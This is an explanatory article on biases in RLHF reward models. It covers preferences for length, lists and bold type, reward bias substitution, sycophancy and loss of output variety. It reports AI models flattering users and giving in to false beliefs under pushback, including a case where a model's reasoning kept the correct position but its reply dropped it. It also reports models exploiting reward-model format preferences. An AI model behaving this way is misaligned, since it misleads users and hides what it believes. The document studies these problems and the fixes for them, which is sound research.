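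Very little data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison that contained the formats from a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs. A reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. When these made up 0.14% of the data (no more than about 100 pairs), the model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it chose them 77.5% of the time. The same share of bold pairs raised the preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%. A few raters who consistently prefer lists could therefore affect everyone who uses the model, if nothing else in the data counteracts their preference.

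Zhang and colleagues then trained language models with these reward models. Lists and bold type became more common even with the reward model whose data contained neither. The increase was larger when the language model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score during training, because the language model could learn which formats scored well and use them more. Adding bold type is also much easier than improving an answer's content.

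### Do people want these features as much as reward models do?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025; final version 2026), compared reward models directly with people on five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user.

Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed in one feature by rewriting each answer twice. For length, they had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to be longer while changing nothing else, and then rewrite the long version to be shorter. They set the original aside and compared the two rewrites, because rewriting can introduce small changes of its own, such as smoother grammar, and both of these answers had been rewritten.

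Four reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged every pair. The paid participants had to explain their choices in writing. For vagueness, where the questions needed expert knowledge, the three judges were the researchers.

The reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features, and on more than 50% of pairs for jargon and for vagueness. The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, whereas people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The models' choices mostly matched people's on lists, and both favored answers that had them.

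Some of the disagreement is noise in the human judgements. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score among the judges, which counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. For length it was 71.9%. Three people tossing coins would score 75%, or a little less if they could also call a tie. The majority vote on length for any one pair is therefore unreliable. The overall difference is more convincing, because people leaned towards the shorter answer and the reward models towards the longer one. A reward model that had accurately learned a weak human preference about length would not reverse it.

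However, the people in the experiment were not the raters whose choices trained the reward models, and many of those choices did not come from people. All four reward models learned from a collection called Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 of its comparisons, the structured answer won 65.5% of the time when the other answer lacked structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that people labelled only about 14,000 of the 82,000 pairs in the first release. GPT-4 labelled another 8,500, and ArmoRM the remaining 59,500. ArmoRM is the reward model that favoured bold type in 98% of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues gave it. A reward model can learn a preference from an earlier one, whether or not any rater shares it.

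### When length is a merit

People may prefer a longer answer because it is more useful or only because it looks more thorough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found evidence of both in the PRISM dataset. For PRISM, people from many countries said what they wanted from an AI model and then rated its answers from 1 to 100.

One analysis covered 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people. Among answers to the same prompt, length was more closely tied to the rating than any of the other eleven features measured. An answer one standard deviation longer than the rest scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for those features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. The survey of what people wanted had asked about factual and informative answers, but not about length. People tended to see longer answers as more factual, though the link was weak. The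 density of numbers and names, a rough measure of specific information, had almost no link to how factual an answer seemed. Together, these results suggest that some raters judged factuality partly by length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found instead that people prefer the shorter answer. The difference may arise because people like extra content and dislike padding. The typical answer in PRISM was only 57 words long, and an answer that short often leaves something out, whereas the longer answers that GPT-4o wrote for Bharadwaj and colleagues were meant to add only words. A reward model that has learned to score answers by word count would reward both content and padding. Another possible explanation is that having to explain a choice in writing makes people read more carefully. In that case, hurried raters would reward padding that they would reject if they had more time, and their preference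 for length would be a bias.

For some people, though, length is a matter of taste. Chen and colleagues searched the written feedback and found that at least 24% of participants had asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% for a shorter one. Participants who asked for shorter answers also gave less weight to length in their other conversations, so their ratings were consistent with their requests. A single score for everyone can't reflect both preferences, even if no rater makes a mistake.

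Fein and colleagues propose a narrower standard, that wordiness alone should never make a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one. Scores may still depend on length in other ways. This standard works for mathematics, where anyone can check which answer is right, but it gives less guidance for advice or a story, where raters are partly judging whether the amount of detail is right.

### Removing formats or adding counterexamples

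The simplest fix is to delete every comparison in which an answer contains a list or bold type. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a full dataset and lost 57% of the comparisons, and the reward model became less accurate at judging answers in general. They had more success training a reward model to give two scores, one for quality and one for format. They trained the quality score to be unrelated to the amount of bold type or the number of list items, and the format score to capture that relationship. This reduced the preference for bold type from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in general accuracy. The method needs a separate count for each format, so it can only remove preferences that someone thought to look for.

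Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterexamples instead. They found comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. Each new comparison paired the original winner with the altered loser, so only the losing answer had the feature. They made between 500 and 1,000 of these comparisons for each feature and trained the reward models further on them.

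| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it, in points | Change in disagreement with people, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The method clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. It also made the reward models choose longer answers less often, but the interval is too wide to tell whether they agreed with people more than before. They may have agreed with people less on structure. People liked the lists, but the counterexamples taught the reward models to associate lists with bad answers. General accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed for any feature.

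### Changing the weight of each comparison

In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet published *Patterning in Practice*, which describes a method that keeps the same comparisons but changes how much each one counts. They began with a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained on Skywork. To measure its bias they used RM-Bench, a test in which each answer comes in a short version, a longer version and a longer version with formatting. On the Easy part, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. On the Normal part the styles match, and on the Hard part the wrong answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one. The reward model scored 87.6% on Easy but 42.4% on Hard, which is worse than guessing.

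To find out which comparisons caused this, the method generates many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model that still fit its data well. Some copies happen to do better than others on the Hard part, and some fit a particular comparison better than others. If the copies that fit a comparison well also tend to do well on Hard, giving that comparison more weight should improve the Hard score. The measure of this effect is called a susceptibility:

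χ(z, φ) = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(z, w) − L(w)]

Here w stands for the internal settings of one copy, and φ(w) is that copy's average penalty on one part of RM-Bench. Its penalty on the training comparison z is ℓ(z, w), and its average penalty over all the training comparisons is L(w). Cov is the covariance across copies. A negative susceptibility means that giving z more weight should lower φ, and so improve performance on that part of the test.

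Wang and colleagues then aimed to raise the penalty on Easy, lower it by the same amount on Hard and lower it by half as much on Normal. They used the susceptibilities to calculate the smallest set of changes to the comparisons' weights that should produce this, scaled the changes up and retrained the reward model. About 5% of the comparisons got negative weights, so they swapped the winner and loser in those. They also tried a finer target that separated five kinds of question, including chat, code and mathematics.

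| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Simple target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Finer target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With the simple target, the reward model's score rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The model relied less on style but did not become better at recognising correct answers, since its score on Normal fell slightly. Wang and colleagues also tried weights based on length alone, which overcorrected so much that the reward model did better on Hard than on Easy.

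As a side effect, the simple target sharply reduced accuracy on safety questions that a model ought to answer, from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy part. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training comparisons in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The preferred response was longer because it answered the question, but the method had cut the average weight of these comparisons to about a quarter of its normal value. When Wang and colleagues reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on Hard remained. The finer target avoided most of the drop without this correction, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score more.

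The weights also raised scores on Hard by 16.0 and 13.6 points for smaller and larger Gemma models, but by only 2.8 points for a Llama model. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, and Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so we don't know how well the method reduces bias on a test that played no part in its design.

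### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A fix that works on the reward model can still fail once a language model trains against it. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model with RLHF and subtracted points for every token it wrote. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels, including zero.

With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. RLHF without the penalty changed neither stated confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

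Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Training still pushes the model towards high scores, so when length no longer raises them, the model gains more from other features that do. Confidence is a likely one, because expressing doubt takes extra words and lowers the scores that reward models give. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The rise in stated confidence was small, though, and some of the lost accuracy may have come from shorter answers leaving less room for reasoning.

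Researchers usually check a repair by running the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a check can't rule out substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof describes four cases with the same reward model, repair and test results, but different base models. After training, one case is a clean success, and in another the answers improve but a different bias shifts. In the other two the answers get worse, in one because another bias has replaced the repaired one, and in the other because the repair removed something useful. The outcomes differ because the base model affects which high-scoring answers the trained model gives.

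They also re-examined a published method that adjusts scores for length. It cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 over a whole set of answers, but training depends on how answers to the same prompt compare with one another. After the adjustment, all four modern reward models they tested gave longer answers to the same prompt lower scores, and for three of them the link between score and length was stronger than before.

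Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repaired reward model by using it to train a language model, or to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring the resulting answers for accuracy, length, confidence and agreement with the user. They reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough evidence to show a clean success. Twelve were shown to improve answers after training or selection, but their effects on the other biases were not reported. No one had measured whether any of the 30 made the trained model more confident.

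## Agreement with the user

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday the company had concluded that the new version was too agreeable. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user when doing so is inaccurate or unwise. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

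OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains what had changed in training. The company combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Other changes involved the model's memory of a user and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably contributed, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

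Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, mostly in tone and style. But the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision. It had relied on users' approval both to train the model and to judge the result, so its evaluation was likely to miss errors caused by training on approval. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

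### Evidence that raters reward agreement

Eighteen months before the update, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had found, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, that paid raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or less assertive. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time on comparisons not used to fit it, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

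Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but strong optimisation can turn a preference of that size into a habit, as it can with a preference for longer answers.

The raters also rewarded truthfulness, which conflicts with agreement when the user is mistaken. To test which preference was stronger, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Five raters compared a convincing answer that agreed with the user to a correction that explained the mistake. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model behind Claude 2 also usually scored an explained correction higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45%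 of the time. When the correction had no explanation, it scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time.

These raters were not the people who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. They can therefore prefer an answer that agrees with a misconception because the answer is persuasive, even if it doesn't flatter them.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. In one test, users asked about famous poems but credited them to the wrong poet. Models repeated the error less often when Sharma and colleagues kept the answer that the reward model scored highest out of up to 32, but more often as Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed.

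### When training makes a model agree more

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia work out what determines the direction. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A(x, y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the belief in prompt x and 0 if y corrects it. The average of A is the share of answers that agree.

Training multiplies each answer's probability in the base model by exp(β × r(x, y))/Z(x), so the new average of A is the base model's average of A × exp(β × r)/Z(x). Z(x) is itself the base model's average of exp(β × r). Subtracting the old average of A therefore leaves a covariance:

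change in agreement = Cov[A(x, y), exp(β × r(x, y))] / Z(x)

The covariance, taken over the base model's answers, is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(β × r). Because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, training increases agreement with a false belief when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones.

Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula can also take this form:

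change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here p is the share of the base model's answers that agree with the user, m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) among those answers, and m₀ is the same average among the corrections. Training increases agreement if m₁ is larger than m₀. If the base model almost always corrects a particular mistake, p × (1 − p) is close to zero, so training usually changes little.

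With weak optimisation, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and the condition becomes a comparison of mean scores:

change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (mean score of agreeing answers − mean score of corrections)

A similar result holds when developers leave the model unchanged and keep the highest-scoring of N answers. The change is then N × Cov[A, U^(N−1)], where U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. As N grows, only answers near the top of the ranking get much weight.

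### How raters' choices create the difference in scores

The scores come from raters, so Shapira and colleagues next ask which choices would make agreeing answers score higher. They look at mixed pairs, in which one answer, y₁, agrees with the user and the other, y₀, corrects the user. Their bias statistic is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

B(x) = average of ln[P(y₁ ≻ y₀) / (1 − P(y₁ ≻ y₀))]

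An even split contributes 0 to this average and a 60% preference for agreement contributes 0.405. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, B equals the difference between the two mean scores. B measures a tendency to side with whoever wrote the prompt. It can be positive for prompts on both sides of the same debate, so collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side would not remove this tendency.

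Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a negative B. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. All the corrections are equally good and score 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers sound plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, so they score 0.405. The rest are absurd and beat a correction once in a thousand times, so they score −6.91. Raters choose the agreeing answer over a correction 54% of the time, but B is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 6.91, or about −0.33.

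If half of the base model's answers agree with the user, training has these effects:

| Optimisation strength β | m₁ | m₀ | Share of answers that agree after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 1 | 49.7% |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 2.03 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 51.9 | 1 | 98% |

At β = 0.1, agreement falls slightly, as the negative B predicts. Stronger training almost eliminates the absurd answers, and the plausible ones then outscore the corrections. B is therefore a guide only to weak optimisation, and the β of 2 to 10 that Rafailov and colleagues used is well beyond that range in this example.

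Strong optimisation can also reduce agreement even when agreeing answers score higher on average, provided that the reward model gives a few excellent corrections very high scores. If every agreeing answer scores 1, one correction in ten scores 3, and the other corrections score 0, the share of answers that agree rises from 50% to 55% under weaker optimisation (β = 0.5) but falls to 15% under stronger optimisation (β = 2).

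Raters' choices rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and in one example from the paper, B is 0.32 but the fitted scores favour corrections by 0.07. B must exceed ε/(δ × (1 − δ)) to guarantee that the scores favour agreement, where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs and every probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, B must be above 0.22, which is equivalent to raters preferring agreement about 56% of the time in every mixed pair.

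### Testing reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often reward models favour agreement. In each prompt, a user either included a wrong guess with a factual question or challenged the model's answer to one by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with a model instructed to support the user and 64 with a model instructed to correct any mistake. They scored all 128 with three public reward models, which had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons.

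The reward models gave corrections a higher mean score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The next test used the reward model's scores to split the prompts into those where it favoured agreement and those where it favoured correction. A different language model answered each prompt N times, and the same reward model picked the best answer. As N grew, the picked answers agreed with the user more often in the first group and less often in the second, as the theory predicts. The result is not very surprising, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, but it shows that a preference measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The language model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

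The two instructions may have changed more than agreement, for example by making supportive answers more encouraging or less hedged. Shapira and colleagues also did not control for length, which strongly affects many reward models' scores. They measured those scores rather than raters' choices, so the experiment cannot show how much of the preference came from raters. Commercial reward models are often much larger and might score the answers differently.

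### A penalty for agreement

Developers could require that a trained model agree with false beliefs no more often than its base model does. Shapira and colleagues prove that exactly one model meets this requirement while staying as close as possible to the ordinary result of RLHF, as measured by KL divergence. To get it, developers subtract a fixed amount, λ, from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

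corrected score = r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y), with λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

In the muscle example, λ is 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.39 at β = 10. In both cases, half of the answers agree with the user after training, the same share as before training. At β = 0.1, λ is zero because training already reduces agreement. Calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computing, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. This value keeps average agreement from rising, though agreement may still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

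The penalty needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training. An AI judge, a small classifier, or a probe of the language model's internal activity could do this. Detection is difficult because people often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. The language model would also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief in words the detector misses.

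The detector must also distinguish false beliefs from true ones. Otherwise the penalty would train the model to contradict people who are right. Factual questions have answers that developers can check, but someone asking whether they were unfair to a friend may not have made any factual mistake.

Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their penalty on agreement. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of N answers. Lamparth and colleagues tried a length penalty that made a model more confident and less accurate, so a penalty on agreement would also need checks for side effects.

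### People who rate answers to their own questions

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. They may also share the user's mistaken belief and choose the answer that looks right to them. This second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person holds the belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that these "author-coupled" ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent people.

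ChatGPT users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to replies to their own messages, while the Project Lily contractors judge replies to strangers. The GPT-4o update fits the conjecture but is weak evidence for it, because OpenAI made several other changes at the same time.

A study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford gives a better idea of how people react to agreement about their own lives. Its experiments involved 2,405 people, according to *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the study. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it again.

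People in this position would probably give a thumbs-up to advice that made them less likely to settle a quarrel. They also want to come back, which is a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction if the company measures satisfaction by return visits. To test the conjecture directly, researchers would have to show the same answers to the person who asked and to independent raters, then train a model on each set of choices. Using independent raters would not solve the whole problem, since the raters in the misconception experiment were independent and still sometimes chose the answer that agreed with the user.

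### Sycophancy from earlier stages of training

Sycophancy also has sources other than raters' choices. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, traced it through 13 versions of five open models, from initial pre-training to release. They gave each version multiple-choice questions and measured how much a wrong suggestion changed the probabilities it assigned to the answers.

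After pre-training, and before any training as assistants, all the models shifted their answers toward claims in the prompt. A professor's opinion shifted the answers more than the opinion of a stranger who was usually wrong. Part of the shift was not deference, because mentioning an option without endorsing it produced between half and all of the shift that the professor's opinion did.

Giving in when a user objects had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version gave them up more often, including versions trained only on examples of good answers and not yet on preference data. In the Tülu 3 family, that first stage produced the most sycophantic version, and training on preferences then reduced the sycophancy. In the OLMo 2 family, sycophancy grew at every stage.

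When the user named a wrong answer in the second message, the released models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Most switched nearly as often when they had been almost certain as when they had been unsure, which suggests they were complying with the user rather than weighing the user's opinion as evidence.

The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and Yao and colleagues could not tell which part of the training data caused the change. Still, their results show a limit of the agreement penalty, which holds a model at the level of sycophancy it had before training on preference data, when that level may already be high.

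### How sycophantic are current models?

Recent models can appear almost free of sycophancy on short tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) gave several of them, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a set of brief probes, and 22 of the 24 sycophancy rates were 0%. The paper concludes that the probes have become too easy.

Longer conversations give very different results. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a user who is wrong, never concedes and makes a new argument every turn. They used 100 questions that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 that assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the false belief or the stereotype as a general truth.

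| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-belief figures include the 2–8% of questions on which a model did not give the correct position in its first answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which may have affected its own result. A human checked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 88. Few users would argue for 25 turns, but three of the four models had given way on more than 40% of the false beliefs after five turns.

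Tang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning where it was available, and found that it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the analysed turns in which a model gave in. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Better knowledge alone would not fix such cases. Appeals to emotion were the tactic most closely linked with models giving in.

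Huang and Zhang (2026) found in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that the way a user disagrees also affects how often models change their verdicts. They asked eleven commercial models to judge whether the action in a short moral story was wrong or acceptable. The user then either stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently or mildly questioned the answer without giving an opinion. The table shows how much more often four of the models changed their verdict in each case than when the user did neither.

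| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

Huang and Zhang found that a model's rank in the panel under one kind of pressure barely predicted its rank under the other. Averages also hid large effects on close calls. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5 was most undecided, an opposing opinion changed its verdict 91.7 points more often. Claude Opus 5 did not move even when it was undecided. Huang and Zhang did not treat the stories' consensus verdicts as the truth, so they counted changed verdicts rather than mistakes.

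A single sycophancy score can therefore mislead, and researchers don't agree on what it should measure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that current research does not check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. The study that Lee describes compared the models' answers with what other people would say. Eleven AI models told users they were in the right 49 percentage points more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters had blamed the writer.

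Newer models are not always less sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. The rise was small but too large to be chance.

### What developers do about it

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when users liked the model. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and to give expert testers' impressions more weight.

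For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training as well. According to the system card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the company collected answers to conversations resembling real use, scored them for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This is close to the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose, and it also depends on how well the scoring works. Thumbs ratings and other user feedback can still reward agreement, so the sycophancy score served as a second signal to offset that preference.

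Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Huang and Zhang's results support this for cases where a user merely questions an answer. When the user states an opposing opinion, however, Sonnet 5 changes its verdict far more often than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also found a slight increase in what it calls "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A reward signal based only on agreement would not penalise these replies, or would even encourage them.

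Google's newest Gemini model missed the company's own target for how balanced its models should be, according to БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a Bulgarian news report from November 2026. The report also covers a German test in which people described their own manipulative or selfish behaviour and asked whether it was all right. The chatbots, all at least a year old, objected nine times out of ten. They were more likely to agree in morally grey areas, such as telling a partner white lies to avoid an argument.

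## Familiar wording and the loss of variety

Trained models also repeat themselves. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, in a new conversation each time. It told 1,008 jokes, and 917 of them were versions of the same 25. Four jokes made up about half the total. The most common, which came up 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. All 25 were old jokes available online.

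Newer models show a similar lack of variety in their stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by different developers, using requests such as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and the name Elias in 26.5%. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. Models fresh from pre-training give far more varied answers, so something in later training reduces the variety.

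### How a preference for likely text narrows a model

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) attributes much of the loss of variety to raters. It argues that people have a "typicality bias", meaning they tend to prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better than the alternative. A company that wants its model to tell fresh jokes does not mean to reward the best-known ones, though some raters might defend their liking for predictable prose.

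A language model already contains a measure of how predictable a text is, namely the probability it gives to that text. Zhang and colleagues therefore split an answer's score into two parts:

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α × log π₀(y | x)

Here u(x, y) is the real merit of answer y, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. RLHF multiplies each answer's base probability, π₀, by exp(β × r). The typicality part of that factor is exp(αβ × log π₀), which is the same as π₀ to the power αβ. Multiplying it by the original π₀ gives

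π(y | x) = π₀(y | x)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × u(x, y)) / Z(x)

If α is zero, answers of equal merit keep the proportions they had in the base model. If α is positive, the power is above one and every gap between them widens.

Suppose a base model knows two equally good jokes and tells one 60% of the time and the other 40%. Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57, so at β = 10 the power is 6.7. The odds of the likelier joke rise from 1.5 to 1.5^6.7, or about 15, and the trained model tells it 94% of the time. A joke can also come to dominate from a much smaller initial share, as in the last column of the table, which starts with ten equally good jokes, one at 19% and the others at 9% each.

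| Optimisation strength β | Power, 1 + αβ | Likelier of two jokes, from 60% | Likeliest of ten jokes, from 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 65% | 26% |
| 2 | 2.14 | 70% | 35% |
| 5 | 3.85 | 83% | 66% |
| 10 | 6.70 | 94% | 94% |

In the earlier example of coffee and tea, the drink that most raters chose took over. Here, one joke can take over even if the raters have no opinion about either. A slight general preference for likely text is enough to favor whichever joke the base model is more likely to produce.

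### Do raters prefer likely text?

Zhang and colleagues start from findings in psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure to them (the mere-exposure effect), and they judge things that come easily to mind to be more likely. Text that is easy to process seems truer and better written, and people examine information less critically when it fits their expectations. Because these findings apply to human judgement in general, Zhang and colleagues looked for the same tendency in preference data.

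The researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores and calculated each answer's likelihood under the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 405B. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to test whether the likelier answer got the higher helpfulness score. The estimated effect of likelihood, α, was 0.57, with a standard error of 0.07. Using a second pre-trained model gave 0.65. When the answers' likelihoods differed by one standard deviation, the likelier answer had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness score.

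Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality, however. The likelier answer may also have been clearer or better organised, in which case some of α would reflect a preference for good writing. Length could also matter, because words late in a long answer are often easier to predict from the text before them, and many raters prefer longer answers anyway.

The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens, but Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average per token. For two answers of n tokens each, a weight of α on the average equals a weight of α/n on the sum, so the power becomes 1 + αβ/n. With 20-token jokes and β = 10, the power is 1.29 instead of 6.7, and the likelier joke goes from 60% to 63%. The rise to 94% applies only to answers one token long, such as a short name. The measured bias is still in the direction the theory predicts,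 but its effect on longer texts is much weaker than the example suggests.

A broader check covered four preference datasets and five pre-trained models, without controlling for correctness. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. The effect was weakest, at 52% to 56%, in a dataset where people compared summaries. AI judges, which also favor predictable text, made some or all of the choices in two of the other datasets.

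### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt and leaves the model as it is. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. If the prompt asks for one joke, that response is the best-known joke, but if it asks for a range of jokes, the response has to contain a range.

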